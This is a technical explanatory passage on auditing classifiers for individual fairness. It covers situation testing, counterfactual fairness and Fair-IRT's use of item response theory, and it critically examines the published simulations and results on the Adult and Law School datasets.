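Finding the neighbours still requires a similarity measure, and the method uses a default one. For a number such as salary, the distance between two people is the difference between their values divided by the range in the data. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The method averages these distances with equal weight, so an irrelevant characteristic counts as much as an essential one. In a small or unusual population, the nearest man may also be quite unlike the complainant.

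### Switching only the protected attribute

With access to the model itself, an auditor can create a perfect match by changing one entry. This is the basis of the situation test score, which Xu and colleagues define for a classifier as

$$STS = 1 - \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, X=x) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\bar{a}, X=x)\right|$$

where $a$ is the person's recorded sex, $\bar{a}$ the other sex and $x$ everything else the model knows. The score involves no search for neighbours, and Fair-IRT takes a matrix of these scores as its input.

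The score corresponds to a special case of the Lipschitz condition, in which two people who differ only in the protected attribute are at distance zero. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) makes a similar connection. It treats similarity as the more general idea, which other definitions approach when similarity is measured only by the non-sensitive attributes, or by what the person would have been like in a counterfactual world.

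For models that predict a quantity, such as a student's grade, Xu and colleagues divide the change by the original prediction:

$$STS = 1 - \lambda\left|\frac{E[\hat{Y} \mid A=a, X=x] - E[\hat{Y} \mid A=\bar{a}, X=x]}{E[\hat{Y} \mid A=a, X=x]}\right|$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. This version isn't symmetric. If the model predicts 100 for a man and 80 for an otherwise identical woman, then with $\lambda=1$ his score is 0.80 and hers is 0.75, although both scores are based on the same difference of 20.

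Xu and colleagues count anyone who scores above 0.5 as fairly treated, a lenient cut-off they chose for simplicity. If a model predicts 0.74 for an applicant as a man and 0.26 as a woman, the score is 0.52, which passes even though sex alone determines whether the applicant clears a decision threshold of 0.5. The score also doesn't show whether the difference helps or harms the person, so a woman who benefits from being a woman can score as badly as one who is disadvantaged by it.

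Proxies pose a more serious problem. If the developer leaves sex out of the inputs, switching it changes nothing and everybody scores exactly 1, even if the model uses other inputs that stand in for sex. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls leaving out such an attribute fairness through unawareness, and *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites research documenting discriminatory practices under race-blind approaches in education, housing, credit and criminal justice.

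Alvarez and Ruggieri built a simulated bank that shows how far this can go. The bank knows only an applicant's annual salary and account balance. It grants a loan if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} > \$225{,}000$$

About 5,000 people apply, 1,712 of them women. In this invented world, being a woman lowers a person's salary by \$15,000 on average and also lowers her balance. The paper's acceptance figures, 13.5% for women and 40% for men, add up to the overall acceptance rate of 53.5%, so they are probably shares of all applicants. If so, the bank accepted about 39% of the women and 61% of the men. Every applicant's situation test score is 1.

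Models of this kind are common in regulated industries. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes US consumer-credit rules that require lenders to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex, and European data-protection law that restricts the collection of ethnic origin. In such cases the switch test is uninformative, and an auditor may lack the data to find neighbours of each sex or race.

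### Changing what depends on sex

Counterfactual fairness addresses proxies by changing them as well. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

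for every outcome $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. The notation $A \leftarrow a'$ means setting the protected attribute to $a'$ and letting everything that depends on it change. $U$ stands for background factors that the protected attribute doesn't influence, perhaps talent or luck, and these stay fixed.

The definition is easy to confuse with the switch test. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a world in which only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal". Taken literally, that would keep the salary fixed too, so the bank would pass.

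To work out the counterfactual, an auditor needs a causal model, which consists of a diagram of what influences what and an equation for each influence. The auditor first infers the person's background factors from the known facts, then sets the protected attribute to its other value, and finally uses the equations to recalculate everything that the attribute affects, directly or indirectly.

One woman whose application the bank rejects has a salary of \$35,000 and a balance of \$7,048. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's causal model, her male counterfactual earns \$50,796 and has a balance of \$13,852. About \$4,700 of the increase in balance comes from the higher salary, because the equations add 30 cents of balance for every extra dollar of salary. The remaining \$2,100 or so comes from removing the direct effect of sex on savings. The counterfactual figures are estimates even though Alvarez and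 Ruggieri wrote the equations themselves, because the salary penalty varies at random from woman to woman and can't be determined from one woman's salary.

She scores 35,000 + 5 × 7,048 = 70,240 under the bank's rule, and her male counterpart scores 50,796 + 5 × 13,852 = 120,056. Both are far below the bank's cutoff of 225,000. The bank would have rejected her as a man too, so by this test it treated her fairly. For 376 other women, 22% of the total, the same comparison changes the bank's decision from rejection to acceptance.

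### Can sex or race change on its own?

Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish between changing only the protected attribute, as the switch test does, and also changing whatever needs to change with it. They prefer the second, following the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that race and sex are social categories that societies have used to divide people and ration their opportunities. A person's salary, address and schooling already reflect their category, so comparing a woman with a man who matches her on all of these leaves out much of what the comparison should measure.

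Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the objection to causal models. A causal diagram contains a node for sex, with arrows leading to its effects. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means in a given society, so there is no separate attribute to switch. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that anyone who asks what a model would have predicted had a person been of another race must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and decide what makes one of them close to the actual world. The data don't settle, for example, whether a loan applicant would have gone into the same profession had she been a man.

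Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that these critics overlook what causal models can do. A properly specified model carries a change of sex through to every attribute that sex affects. This is a good answer to the complaint about holding all else equal, but not to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's deeper complaint, because the model still has a separate node for sex. Proper specification also requires a lot. It usually involves assuming that no hidden factor influences two of the model's variables at once, which Alvarez and Ruggieri admit is hard to test. They regard the causal model as a view that the interested parties agree on, and accept that other models could describe the same data.

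Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* that causal diagrams are rarely available and often contested. Their method instead requires a declared policy that sorts the inputs into three kinds: those the protected attribute doesn't affect, those it affects but the model may legitimately use, and forbidden proxies. On credit, healthcare and criminal justice data, the method reduced the number of decisions that flipped under a simulated change of protected attribute by up to 98% compared with other approaches. They state that they enforce a policy and don't decide what it should be. Someone else must still decide whether a bank may use a salary that discrimination has lowered, and the flip rate depends on that decision.

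### Comparing her with men like her counterfactual

Counterfactual situation testing combines the causal model with the search for neighbours. Alvarez and Ruggieri build the control group as before, from the $k$ women most similar to the complainant. They build the test group from the $k$ men most similar to her counterfactual. The formulas for $\Delta p$ and its margin stay the same.

For the woman earning \$35,000, this means comparing women who earn about as much as she does with men who earn about \$50,796 and have balances around \$13,852. Alvarez and Ruggieri justify the unequal comparison by arguing that if a woman has to work harder than a man to reach the same salary, matching them on salary understates what she achieved. Dwork and colleagues had allowed for something similar in their framework, citing admissions offices that add points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

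This applicant illustrates how to build the groups, but the method would not detect her case. A man earning \$50,796 needs a balance of nearly \$35,000 to get the loan, and in the simulation the men near her counterfactual have far less. The bank rejects them too, so $\Delta p$ is about zero. The women the method detects are typically much better off. The table gives averages for the 233 cases that counterfactual situation testing found and ordinary situation testing missed, with 15 people in each group.

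| | Women like the complainant | Men like the complainant | Men like her counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | \$86,332 | \$85,911 | \$96,898 |
| Balance | \$24,734 | \$24,790 | \$28,677 |
| Salary + 5 × balance | \$210,003 | \$209,862 | \$240,284 |
| Rejected, out of 15 | 13.7 | 14.8 | 0.8 |

Men with the same finances as these women also fail to get a loan, so ordinary situation testing detects no unfairness. But without the penalty, the women's finances would have resembled those of men who nearly all get loans.

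### How many cases does each method find?

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested the methods on the records of 21,790 real law school applicants in the United States. They simulated the admission decisions with a rule they invented, based on admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The rule is set at the standard of a top school and admits 505 people. The table gives the number of cases with 15 people in each group, and in brackets the number that were statistically significant.

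| Method | Loans: sex | Law school: race | Law school: sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 (44) | 33 (28) | 77 (57) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (241) | 231 (190) | 56 (20) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (272) | 256 (244) | 78 (43) |
| The same, counting the complainant and her counterfactual | 420 (272) | 286 (244) | 99 (54) |

Taking the causal model into account makes a large difference for loans and for race, but hardly any for sex in the law school data. For sex, ordinary situation testing finds more significant cases than the version that uses the causal model (57 against 43). It also finds more with groups of 250, but fewer at the three sizes in between.

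Finding more cases does not in itself make a method better. The bank's rule ignores sex, so a man and a woman with identical finances always get the same decision. All 55 cases from ordinary situation testing must therefore come from imperfect matches. The averages support this: the women in these comparisons score \$224,837 under the bank's rule, just below the threshold, and the men score \$227,919, just above it. These cases are false alarms by the method's own standard of comparing like with like. The same applies to the law school rule, which ignores race and sex.

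Counterfactual situation testing avoids this criticism to the extent that the causal model is right, because the two groups are meant to differ. But it then tends to find whatever disadvantage the model contains. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that testing in settings already known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. They designed the method for indirect discrimination under EU law, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and they offer its results only as initial evidence. The bank could still argue that it has a legitimate business need to consider salaries and balances.

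They also report that the method finds discrimination even where a model is counterfactually fair. If the groups include the complainant and her counterfactual, it detects all 376 cases that counterfactual fairness does and 44 more. The published averages imply, however, that all 44 women got the loan. Their test groups contain no rejections, and each includes the complainant's male counterfactual, so the bank would have accepted him. The counterfactual test found that she did no worse than he did, so the bank must have accepted her too. The method flagged these cases because the bank had rejected some similar but slightly poorer women. That may be worth knowing about the bank, but it is a strange reason to conclude that the bank treated the women it accepted unfairly.

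The number of cases also depends on the size of the groups. Increasing the group size from 15 people to 250 raises the number of loan cases from 288 to 534 under counterfactual situation testing, and from 55 to 204 under ordinary situation testing. Larger groups make each comparison less sensitive to odd decisions but include people who are less like the complainant. If the groups grow until they include every woman and every man, $\Delta p$ becomes the demographic parity gap, which is the same for every complainant.

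### Two protected attributes at once

A non-white woman may want to complain about her treatment as a non-white woman in particular. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises multiple discrimination, where she must show that she suffered separately because of her race and because of her sex, but not intersectional discrimination, which concerns the combination. They tested the law school data for both. For multiple discrimination, they ran the race and sex tests separately and counted the people found to be discriminated against in both. For intersectional discrimination, they treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute and compared each complainant's group with everybody else.

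With 15 people in each group, counterfactual situation testing found 8 cases of multiple discrimination, 4 of them significant, among roughly 1,800 non-white women. It found 130 cases of intersectional discrimination, all significant. With groups of 250, it found 40 cases of multiple discrimination and 199 of intersectional discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this the first evidence for legal scholars' concern that tests for multiple discrimination miss intersectional discrimination.

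Much of the gap comes from requiring women to pass two tests. The sex test alone detected only 78 women of any race, so the number who passed both could not have reached 130. Among the women who had an intersectional case but not a multiple one, race accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested these women by race alone, the average rejection rates were 93% in the control groups and 23% in the test groups. When they tested by sex alone, the rates were 96% and 94%. Many of these women could probably have brought an ordinary claim about race, and lawyers advise complainants to focus on the dominant attribute. The result is good evidence that requiring proof of both claims leaves people out, but weaker evidence of a harm specific to being a non-white woman.

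## How does item response theory profile both models and people?

A response matrix for 20 models and 1,000 people holds 20,000 per-person scores, too many to read one at a time. Averaging each row and column condenses them, but a person's column average hides how their scores differ between models. Suppose that Eva and Finn both average 0.6 on the situation test, which measures how little a prediction changes when an auditor switches only the person's sex. Eva scores well under the models that are fair to most people and badly under the others, while Finn has the opposite pattern. Moving to a generally fairer model would therefore help Eva and harm Finn.

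Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, can distinguish Eva from Finn. It estimates one number for each model and two for each person, which reduces the 20,000 scores to 2,020 numbers.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination in an exam

IRT dates from the mid-20th century, and its main use is in analysing exams. It treats each answer as partly a matter of chance, with a probability that depends on the student and the question. In the standard version, the probability of a correct answer is

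$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(t-d)}}$$

Here $t$ is the student's ability, $d$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination. (Discrimination is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with unfair treatment. Nor does this $a$ have anything to do with the $a$ that stood for a person's sex in earlier formulas.)

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Discrimination sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. Take a question of difficulty 1. If its discrimination is 2, a student of ability 0 has a 12% chance and a student of ability 2 has an 88% chance. If its discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of which student is better. The question's item characteristic curve plots the chance of a correct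 answer against ability, and it is S-shaped for this formula.

The simpler Rasch model sets $a=1$ for every question, and the more elaborate three-parameter model adds the probability that a very weak student guesses the right answer.

*Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five students answer five questions, and three of the students get three questions right. Counting correct answers or using the Rasch model would rank those three equally. The three-parameter model gives them expected totals of 3.46, 3.17 and 3.06. The student with the highest total missed the hardest question, which the second-ranked student answered correctly.

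This looks odd, because researchers often describe ability as a reward for answering hard questions. In the standard formula, though, if everyone takes the same exam, a correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination, whatever its difficulty. The three students' correct answers have total discriminations of 4.21, 3.98 and 3.77, which is the same order as their expected totals. (The guessing parameter complicates the arithmetic slightly, and nobody should estimate anything from a real exam with five students.)

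Examiners don't know students' abilities or the questions' parameters in advance. A classic solution, Birnbaum's method, starts with a rough guess at each student's ability, such as the number of correct answers. It then estimates the questions' parameters from those abilities, re-estimates the abilities from the parameters, and repeats.

### From students to classifiers

In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues treated classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, as students and each case in a dataset as an exam question. They tested 128 classifiers from 15 families, along with artificial ones that were always right, always wrong or guessed at random.

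They objected, as Xu and colleagues later did, that averages and pairwise wins hide which cases a technique fails on. Counting how many classifiers get a case right isn't enough either, because it doesn't show which ones succeed. If only 10% succeed, the case is hard, but it has high discrimination only if they are the best tenth rather than a random tenth.

These early studies recorded only right and wrong answers. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *$\beta^3$-IRT*, extended the method to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They recorded the probability that each of 12 classifiers gave to the correct category. Because the meaning of "ability" depends on which scores the matrix contains, it now reflected confidence in the right answer as well as correctness. On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the AdaBoost classifier had the third-highest accuracy of the nine standard ones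 but the lowest ability, because its probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles (2023), in *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory*, widened the scope from one dataset to many. They also reversed the roles, treating whole datasets as the test-takers and algorithms as the questions. From each algorithm's parameters, they calculated how consistent it is, how hard a dataset it can handle, and whether it is anomalous, meaning it does better on hard datasets than on easy ones. *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* (2025) continues this line of work by estimating the difficulty of 509 datasets.

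Fair-IRT, which Kandanaarachchi helped to develop, applies the approach to fairness scores instead of accuracy.

### The five steps of Fair-IRT

In Fair-IRT, the models are the test-takers and the people are the questions. Xu and colleagues set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Several companies each build a model for the same task.
2. A public agency runs every model on its own sample of people and records the predictions.
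3. The agency calculates the situation test scores and enters them in a response matrix.
4. It fits an IRT model to the matrix. This gives an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each person.
5. It uses these estimates to rank the models, draw a curve for each person and pick out people whose treatment needs investigation.

A model with high ability tends to treat people fairly. Models tend to treat a person with high difficulty unfairly, and fair models treat a person with high discrimination very differently than unfair models do.

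Whether models or people take the exam matters because each question gets two parameters and each test-taker only one. In Fair-IRT, two models with the same ability have the same expected score for every person. In the opening hiring example, Models 1 and 2 had equal averages but gave Chloe 0.30 and 0.75. If Fair-IRT estimated equal abilities for them, it would have to treat that difference as noise. Using the models as the questions, as Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles did, would give each model two parameters. A model that treated people like Chloe well and most others badly could then be identified as anomalous.

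The method accepts other per-person scores, as long as they relate the prediction to the protected attribute. Xu and colleagues define one alternative, the equalised score, which compares the two predictions for a given true outcome. But a trained model doesn't have the true outcome when it makes a prediction, so the equalised score will be identical to the situation test score unless someone adds the outcome to the inputs.

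### The curve for one person

Situation test scores lie between 0 and 1, so Xu and colleagues use the model that Chen and colleagues developed for scores of this kind. It treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\left(\left(\frac{t}{d}\right)^{a}, \left(\frac{1-t}{1-d}\right)^{a}\right)$$

The model's ability $t$ and the person's difficulty $d$ now also lie between 0 and 1, while the person's discrimination $a$ can be any number. The average of the distribution gives the person's item characteristic curve:

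$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{d}{1-d}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{-a}}$$

For a person with $d=0.6$ and $a=2$, the person's part of the formula is $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$. For a model of ability 0.5, the model's part is 1, so the expected score is 1/3.25, or about 0.31. For a model of ability 0.8, the model's part is $4^{-2} = 1/16$, and the expected score rises to about 0.88. The table gives expected scores for four people with the same difficulty, 0.6, but different discriminations.

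| Person's discrimination | Model ability 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

All four curves pass through 0.5 where ability equals difficulty, with a slope of $a/(4d(1-d))$ there. If discrimination is above 1, the curve is S-shaped. If it is exactly 1, the curve bends gently, or is straight if the difficulty is 0.5. Between 0 and 1, the curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle, so the person's score mainly separates very unfair and very fair models from those in between. If discrimination is negative, the curve falls as ability rises.

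These are only expected scores, and under the beta distribution actual scores can vary widely around them. For the person with $d=0.6$ and $a=2$ and a model of ability 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.26, almost as large as the expected score of 0.31.

Chen and colleagues present the variety of shapes as an advantage over the standard S-curve, and Xu and colleagues repeat the point. The two formulas are closer than they look. The new curve can also be written as

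$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a\left(\log\frac{t}{1-t}-\log\frac{d}{1-d}\right)}}$$

This is the exam formula with ability and difficulty converted to log-odds, so the new shapes come from mapping an unlimited scale onto the range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues found that their model predicted students' answers better than a model based on the standard curve in all 33 online courses they tried, and they attribute this to the extra shapes. But both models can produce the same expected scores. A likelier explanation is that they started their own model from each student's record of right and wrong answers and the standard model from random numbers. In one of their two tests, the standard model did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 on 26 of the 33 courses. Scores between 0 and 1 are easier to read, which is reason enough to use their model, but it doesn't capture patterns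 that the standard one would miss.

### When fairer models treat someone less fairly

The person in the table with a discrimination of −1 is like Finn. This person's expected score falls from 0.60 under a model of ability 0.5 to 0.27 under a model of ability 0.8. Xu and colleagues call such people "special individuals" and recommend that the agency investigate their cases.

Cardoso and colleagues note that an exam question that good students get wrong more often than weak ones probably has a mistake in it, and that test designers normally discard it. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of their test cases, most of the cases with negative discrimination were mislabelled ones. Without the false labels, no cases had negative discrimination. Mislabelling can't explain negative values in Fair-IRT, because the situation test score doesn't use labels. A negative value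 there could mean that a model relies on sex in an unusual way for people with a certain combination of characteristics, or it could be an estimation error.

An agency can't discard people with negative discriminations as an examiner would discard such questions, but keeping them in the matrix can make a model look less fair for treating them fairly. A test-taker's score on each question counts towards ability in proportion to the question's discrimination, so when the discrimination is negative, a higher score lowers the ability estimate. Suppose the model of ability 0.8 gives the person with discrimination −1 a score of 0.9 instead of the expected 0.27. If the other parameters stay the same, lowering the model's ability estimate improves the fit. The effect will usually be small if few people have negative discriminations, but it is a reason not to rank models by ability alone.

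### Fitting the curves

Xu and colleagues estimate all the parameters together by gradient descent, a standard way of reducing error in small steps. Starting from initial values, the algorithm repeatedly calculates the expected score in every cell, measures the total difference from the observed scores, and works out how a small change in each parameter would affect that total. It then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the total. To keep abilities and difficulties between 0 and 1, the algorithm adjusts numbers that can take any value and converts them with the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but discrimination needs no conversion.

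The published algorithm doesn't specify how to measure the difference, so this example uses squared error to illustrate one step. Suppose a single cell has an observed score of 0.9, and the model's ability and the person's difficulty both start at 0.5, with a discrimination of 1. The expected score is 0.5, which is too low. With a step size of 1, the loop raises the ability to 0.55 and lowers the difficulty to 0.45, which raises the expected score to 0.60. Discrimination doesn't change here because it has no effect when ability equals difficulty. In a full matrix, every other score in the same row also influences the ability, and every other score in the same column influences the difficulty.

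The loop can converge to the wrong parameters, because different parameters can produce the same score. For a model with an ability of 0.8, a person's expected score is 0.88 with either a difficulty of 0.6 and a discrimination of 2, or a difficulty of 0.91 and a discrimination of −2. If the loop starts with the wrong sign for a person's discrimination, it may never correct the sign, and it will shift the person's difficulty to a wrong value to compensate.

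In *$\beta^4$-IRT*, Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They created a matrix of 1,000 test-takers and 1,000 questions from known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters with Chen and colleagues' model.

| Fitting method | Discriminations with the wrong sign, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 109 |
| Original model, holding discrimination at 1 for the first 1,000 rounds | 37 |
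| New model with separate parameters for sign and size | 77 |
| New model with starting values taken from the data | 0 |

The successful version starts each test-taker's ability at their average score and each question's difficulty at one minus the question's average score. It sets the sign of each question's discrimination from the correlation between test-takers' average scores and their scores on that question, then keeps the sign fixed.

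In further tests with 20 test-takers and 100 questions, closer to the size of a fairness audit, the original model got 3% to 4.4% of the signs wrong even with the early rounds held fixed, while the new version got at most about 0.5% wrong. The original model's ability estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the true values, but its difficulty estimates had a correlation of only about 0.75 to 0.82. The new version raised the correlation for difficulty to about 0.97.

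These results matter for Fair-IRT because it uses a negative sign to mark a person for investigation. Its published algorithm includes a step to initialise the parameters but doesn't specify how. An agency could guard against false alarms by repeating the fit from several starting points and checking that the person's scores fall as the models' average scores rise.

### The models have to differ

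Fair-IRT explicitly assumes that the models vary widely in fairness. Xu and colleagues say that the method can't work properly if all the models are equally fair, and they warn against selecting a set of fair models before applying it.

Estimating a person's curve requires points at several abilities. If every model has an ability of 0.8, each person's scores give the height of their curve at 0.8 but not its direction. The two people described above, with discriminations of 2 and −2, would then be impossible to tell apart. Adding a model of ability 0.5 would make them easy to distinguish, because their expected scores for that model are 0.31 and 0.99.

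Xu and colleagues believe that real models easily satisfy the assumption, since models link the protected attribute to the outcome in different and often opaque ways. This is plausible for models that use the attribute as an input, but it fails when lenders or employers leave the attribute out, because every score is then 1 and there is no variation to fit.

The assumption also makes the results relative to the models in the set. Someone can have a high difficulty because the agency happened to collect models that treat people like them badly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) similarly object to using IRT on AI systems in general because its parameters are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which systems and tests the researchers included.

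### A simulation with 20 models and 50 people

To show how to read the parameters, Xu and colleagues simulated 20 models and 50 people. Forty-three people had positive discrimination values and seven had negative ones. Models with higher ability had higher average expected scores, and no model departed far from this pattern.

The seven negative values don't indicate how common such people are in reality. Chen and colleagues assume by default that discriminations follow a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, which would produce about eight negative values in 50. If the simulation used a similar distribution, its design produced the special individuals. Xu and colleagues chose a simulation because the true parameters are known, but they use it to illustrate the method and don't report how closely the estimates matched those parameters.

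The values listed beside the models, which appear to be their abilities, range from 0.18 to 0.78. Only three are below 0.46, and all three are below 0.25. The left-hand side of every person's curve therefore depends on three models, even in a simulation designed to satisfy the assumption of variety.

### Flat curves

Some people get much the same score from every model. Xu and colleagues identify them with a flatness indicator, which adds up the steepness of a person's curve at each model's ability, ignoring whether the curve rises or falls:

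$$FI = \sum_{\text{models}} \left|\text{slope at } t\right|, \quad \text{where the slope is } \frac{a \times s(1-s)}{t(1-t)}$$

Here $s$ is the expected score at ability $t$, and the expression is a shorter form of the paper's slope formula. A low total means a flat curve. With the simulation's 20 models, a straight line from 0 to 1 would have a total of 20, while the five flattest curves had totals from 2.70 to 7.57. Dividing those totals by 20 gives average slopes of 0.14 to 0.38, so a 0.1 increase in a model's ability would raise or lower these people's expected scores by only about 0.01 to 0.04. The total grows with the number of models, so studies of different sizes can be compared only after dividing by that number.

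Curves can be flat for different reasons. Person 1 in the simulation has a difficulty of 0.94, and the expected score stays below 0.02 for all abilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Person 15 has a moderate difficulty but a discrimination between 0 and 1. (The paper swaps the two explanations, but the values in its graphs are clear.) For example, someone with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.2 would have expected scores between 0.48 and 0.52 over the same range. A curve can also be flat because every model treats the person well, so the indicator is useful only together with the height of the curve.

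None of the 20 models treats Person 1 fairly, and swapping one for another would hardly help, although a much fairer model might. Xu and colleagues conclude instead that when a curve is flat, the unfairness comes from the individual, and they attribute Person 1's low scores to "inherent characteristics". This goes too far, because a low situation test score always reflects something the model does. Person 1's curve also isn't flat everywhere, since the expected score would be about 0.59 at an ability of 0.95.

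### Dividing unfairness between the person and the model

The curve multiplies a person's discrimination by the gap between ability and difficulty, so it has no separate parts for the person and the model. Xu and colleagues therefore also fit a Rasch version, which sets every discrimination to 1. The formula then splits into a sum:

$$\log\frac{1-s}{s} = \log\frac{d}{1-d} + \log\frac{1-t}{t}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of unfairness. It is positive when the expected score is below 0.5, the threshold used for unfair treatment. The first term on the right belongs to the person and the second to the model.

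For Person 1 under Model 5, the person's term (3.07) and the model's term (−0.24) add up to 2.83, which gives an expected score of about 0.06. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the unfairness comes mainly from the individual. A model would need a term of −3.07, equivalent to an ability of about 0.96, to raise Person 1's expected score to 0.5.

The sum is informative, but the split between the two terms is partly arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from every person's term and adding 2 to every model's leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Person 1 then contributes 1.07 and Model 5 contributes 1.76, so most of the unfairness seems to come from the model. Both versions fit equally well because the fitting loop compares only expected and observed scores, so the split it produces depends on the starting values.

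Such a shift doesn't change the difference between two people's terms or between two models' terms. If one person's term is 2 higher than another's, it stays 2 higher. The Rasch version can therefore support a statement that Person 1 fares worse than someone else under the same model, or that one model is fairer than another by a certain amount.

The version with every discrimination set to 1 can be used to compare models only if we assume that a fairer model is fairer to everybody. It makes all the curves rise, including those of people like the seven in the simulation whose curves should fall. Anyone using this version to choose a model for those seven people would pick one of those that treat them worst. Xu and colleagues accept that it fits less well than the full version and recommend it as a supplement.

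## What did the profiles find, and can their parameters be trusted?

Xu and colleagues tested Fair-IRT on two real datasets, the Adult census records and a survey of US law students. They built their own models because no companies had submitted any. They used H2O, software that automatically trains many kinds of model for the same task, and added no corrections for fairness. From each dataset they drew 1,000 people at random and calculated each model's situation test score for every person, with sex as the protected attribute.

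### Twenty-four income models

The 24 models that predict high incomes on Adult are of six types, with four models of each. In the table, AUC measures accuracy as the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner.

| Type of model | AUC | Ability | Average situation test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees (XRT) | 0.816–0.920 | 0.821–0.945 | 0.690–0.864 |
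| Stacked ensemble (SE) | 0.819–0.929 | 0.810–0.883 | 0.694–0.793 |
| Gradient boosting (GBM) | 0.816–0.928 | 0.810–0.912 | 0.701–0.771 |
| Random forest (DRF) | 0.811–0.919 | 0.546–0.831 | 0.443–0.694 |
| Neural network (DL) | 0.765–0.914 | 0.541–0.777 | 0.451–0.675 |
| Linear model (GLM) | 0.745–0.913 | 0.435–0.482 | 0.381–0.437 |

More accurate models tended to be fairer, but the correlation between AUC and ability was only about 0.48. The type of model mattered more. The most accurate linear model and the most accurate extremely randomised trees (XRT) model had almost the same AUC (0.913 and 0.920), but their abilities were 0.473 and 0.935. One plausible reason is that a linear model gives sex the same weight for everybody, while XRT models choose their splits partly at random and so spread their reliance over many inputs. In the law school experiment, though, the linear model came fifth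 out of 15 on ability.

The most accurate model, a stacked ensemble, has an AUC of 0.929 and an average score of 0.793. Replacing it with the XRT model whose AUC is 0.920 would raise the average score to 0.864 with little loss of accuracy. A buyer would want to know this, but the average scores alone show it.

Xu and colleagues also published results for the five people with the flattest item characteristic curves, using the Rasch version of the method, which sets every person's discrimination to 1. Person 343's estimated score is below 0.5, their cut-off for fair treatment, under nine models and above it under the other 15. The score ranges from 0.19 to 0.26 under the four linear models and from 0.58 to 0.84 under the four XRT models. Person 400 scores above the cut-off under all 24 models, and Persons 541 and 210 do so under only six.

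These figures suggest that Person 343's treatment depends heavily on the choice of model, but the full version of Fair-IRT suggests the opposite. In the full version, Person 343's curve has an average slope of about 0.15, so moving from the least able model to the most able would change the expected score by less than 0.1, compared with 0.65 in the Rasch version. The two versions differ because a flat curve in the middle of the range means a discrimination near zero, which the Rasch version replaces with 1. The Rasch version therefore fits badly for some of the people Xu and colleagues used it to examine. Person 343's 24 actual scores would show how much the choice of model matters, but the paper doesn't include them.

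Another run on Adult used race as the protected attribute, with 14 models instead of 24. Of the five people with the flattest curves, four pass under every model, and the fifth, Person 838, fails under five models. Xu and colleagues offer this run as evidence that the framework isn't tied to one attribute. It shows that the procedure can be run with race, but they don't compare the results with those for sex.

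### Law students who fail under every model

The 15 Law School models predict students' first-year grades. Their typical errors (root mean square error) are nearly the same, from 0.863 to 0.886, but their abilities range from 0.56 to 0.93. Accuracy doesn't indicate fairness here, since the three least accurate models include the one with the highest ability and the two with the lowest.

Four of the five people with the flattest curves fail under all 15 models, with estimated scores between 0.005 and 0.20. Person 572 passes under all 15, with scores between 0.93 and 0.996. On their face, these are the kind of results individual profiles are meant to produce, since they identify four people whom no available model treats fairly and one whom every model treats fairly.

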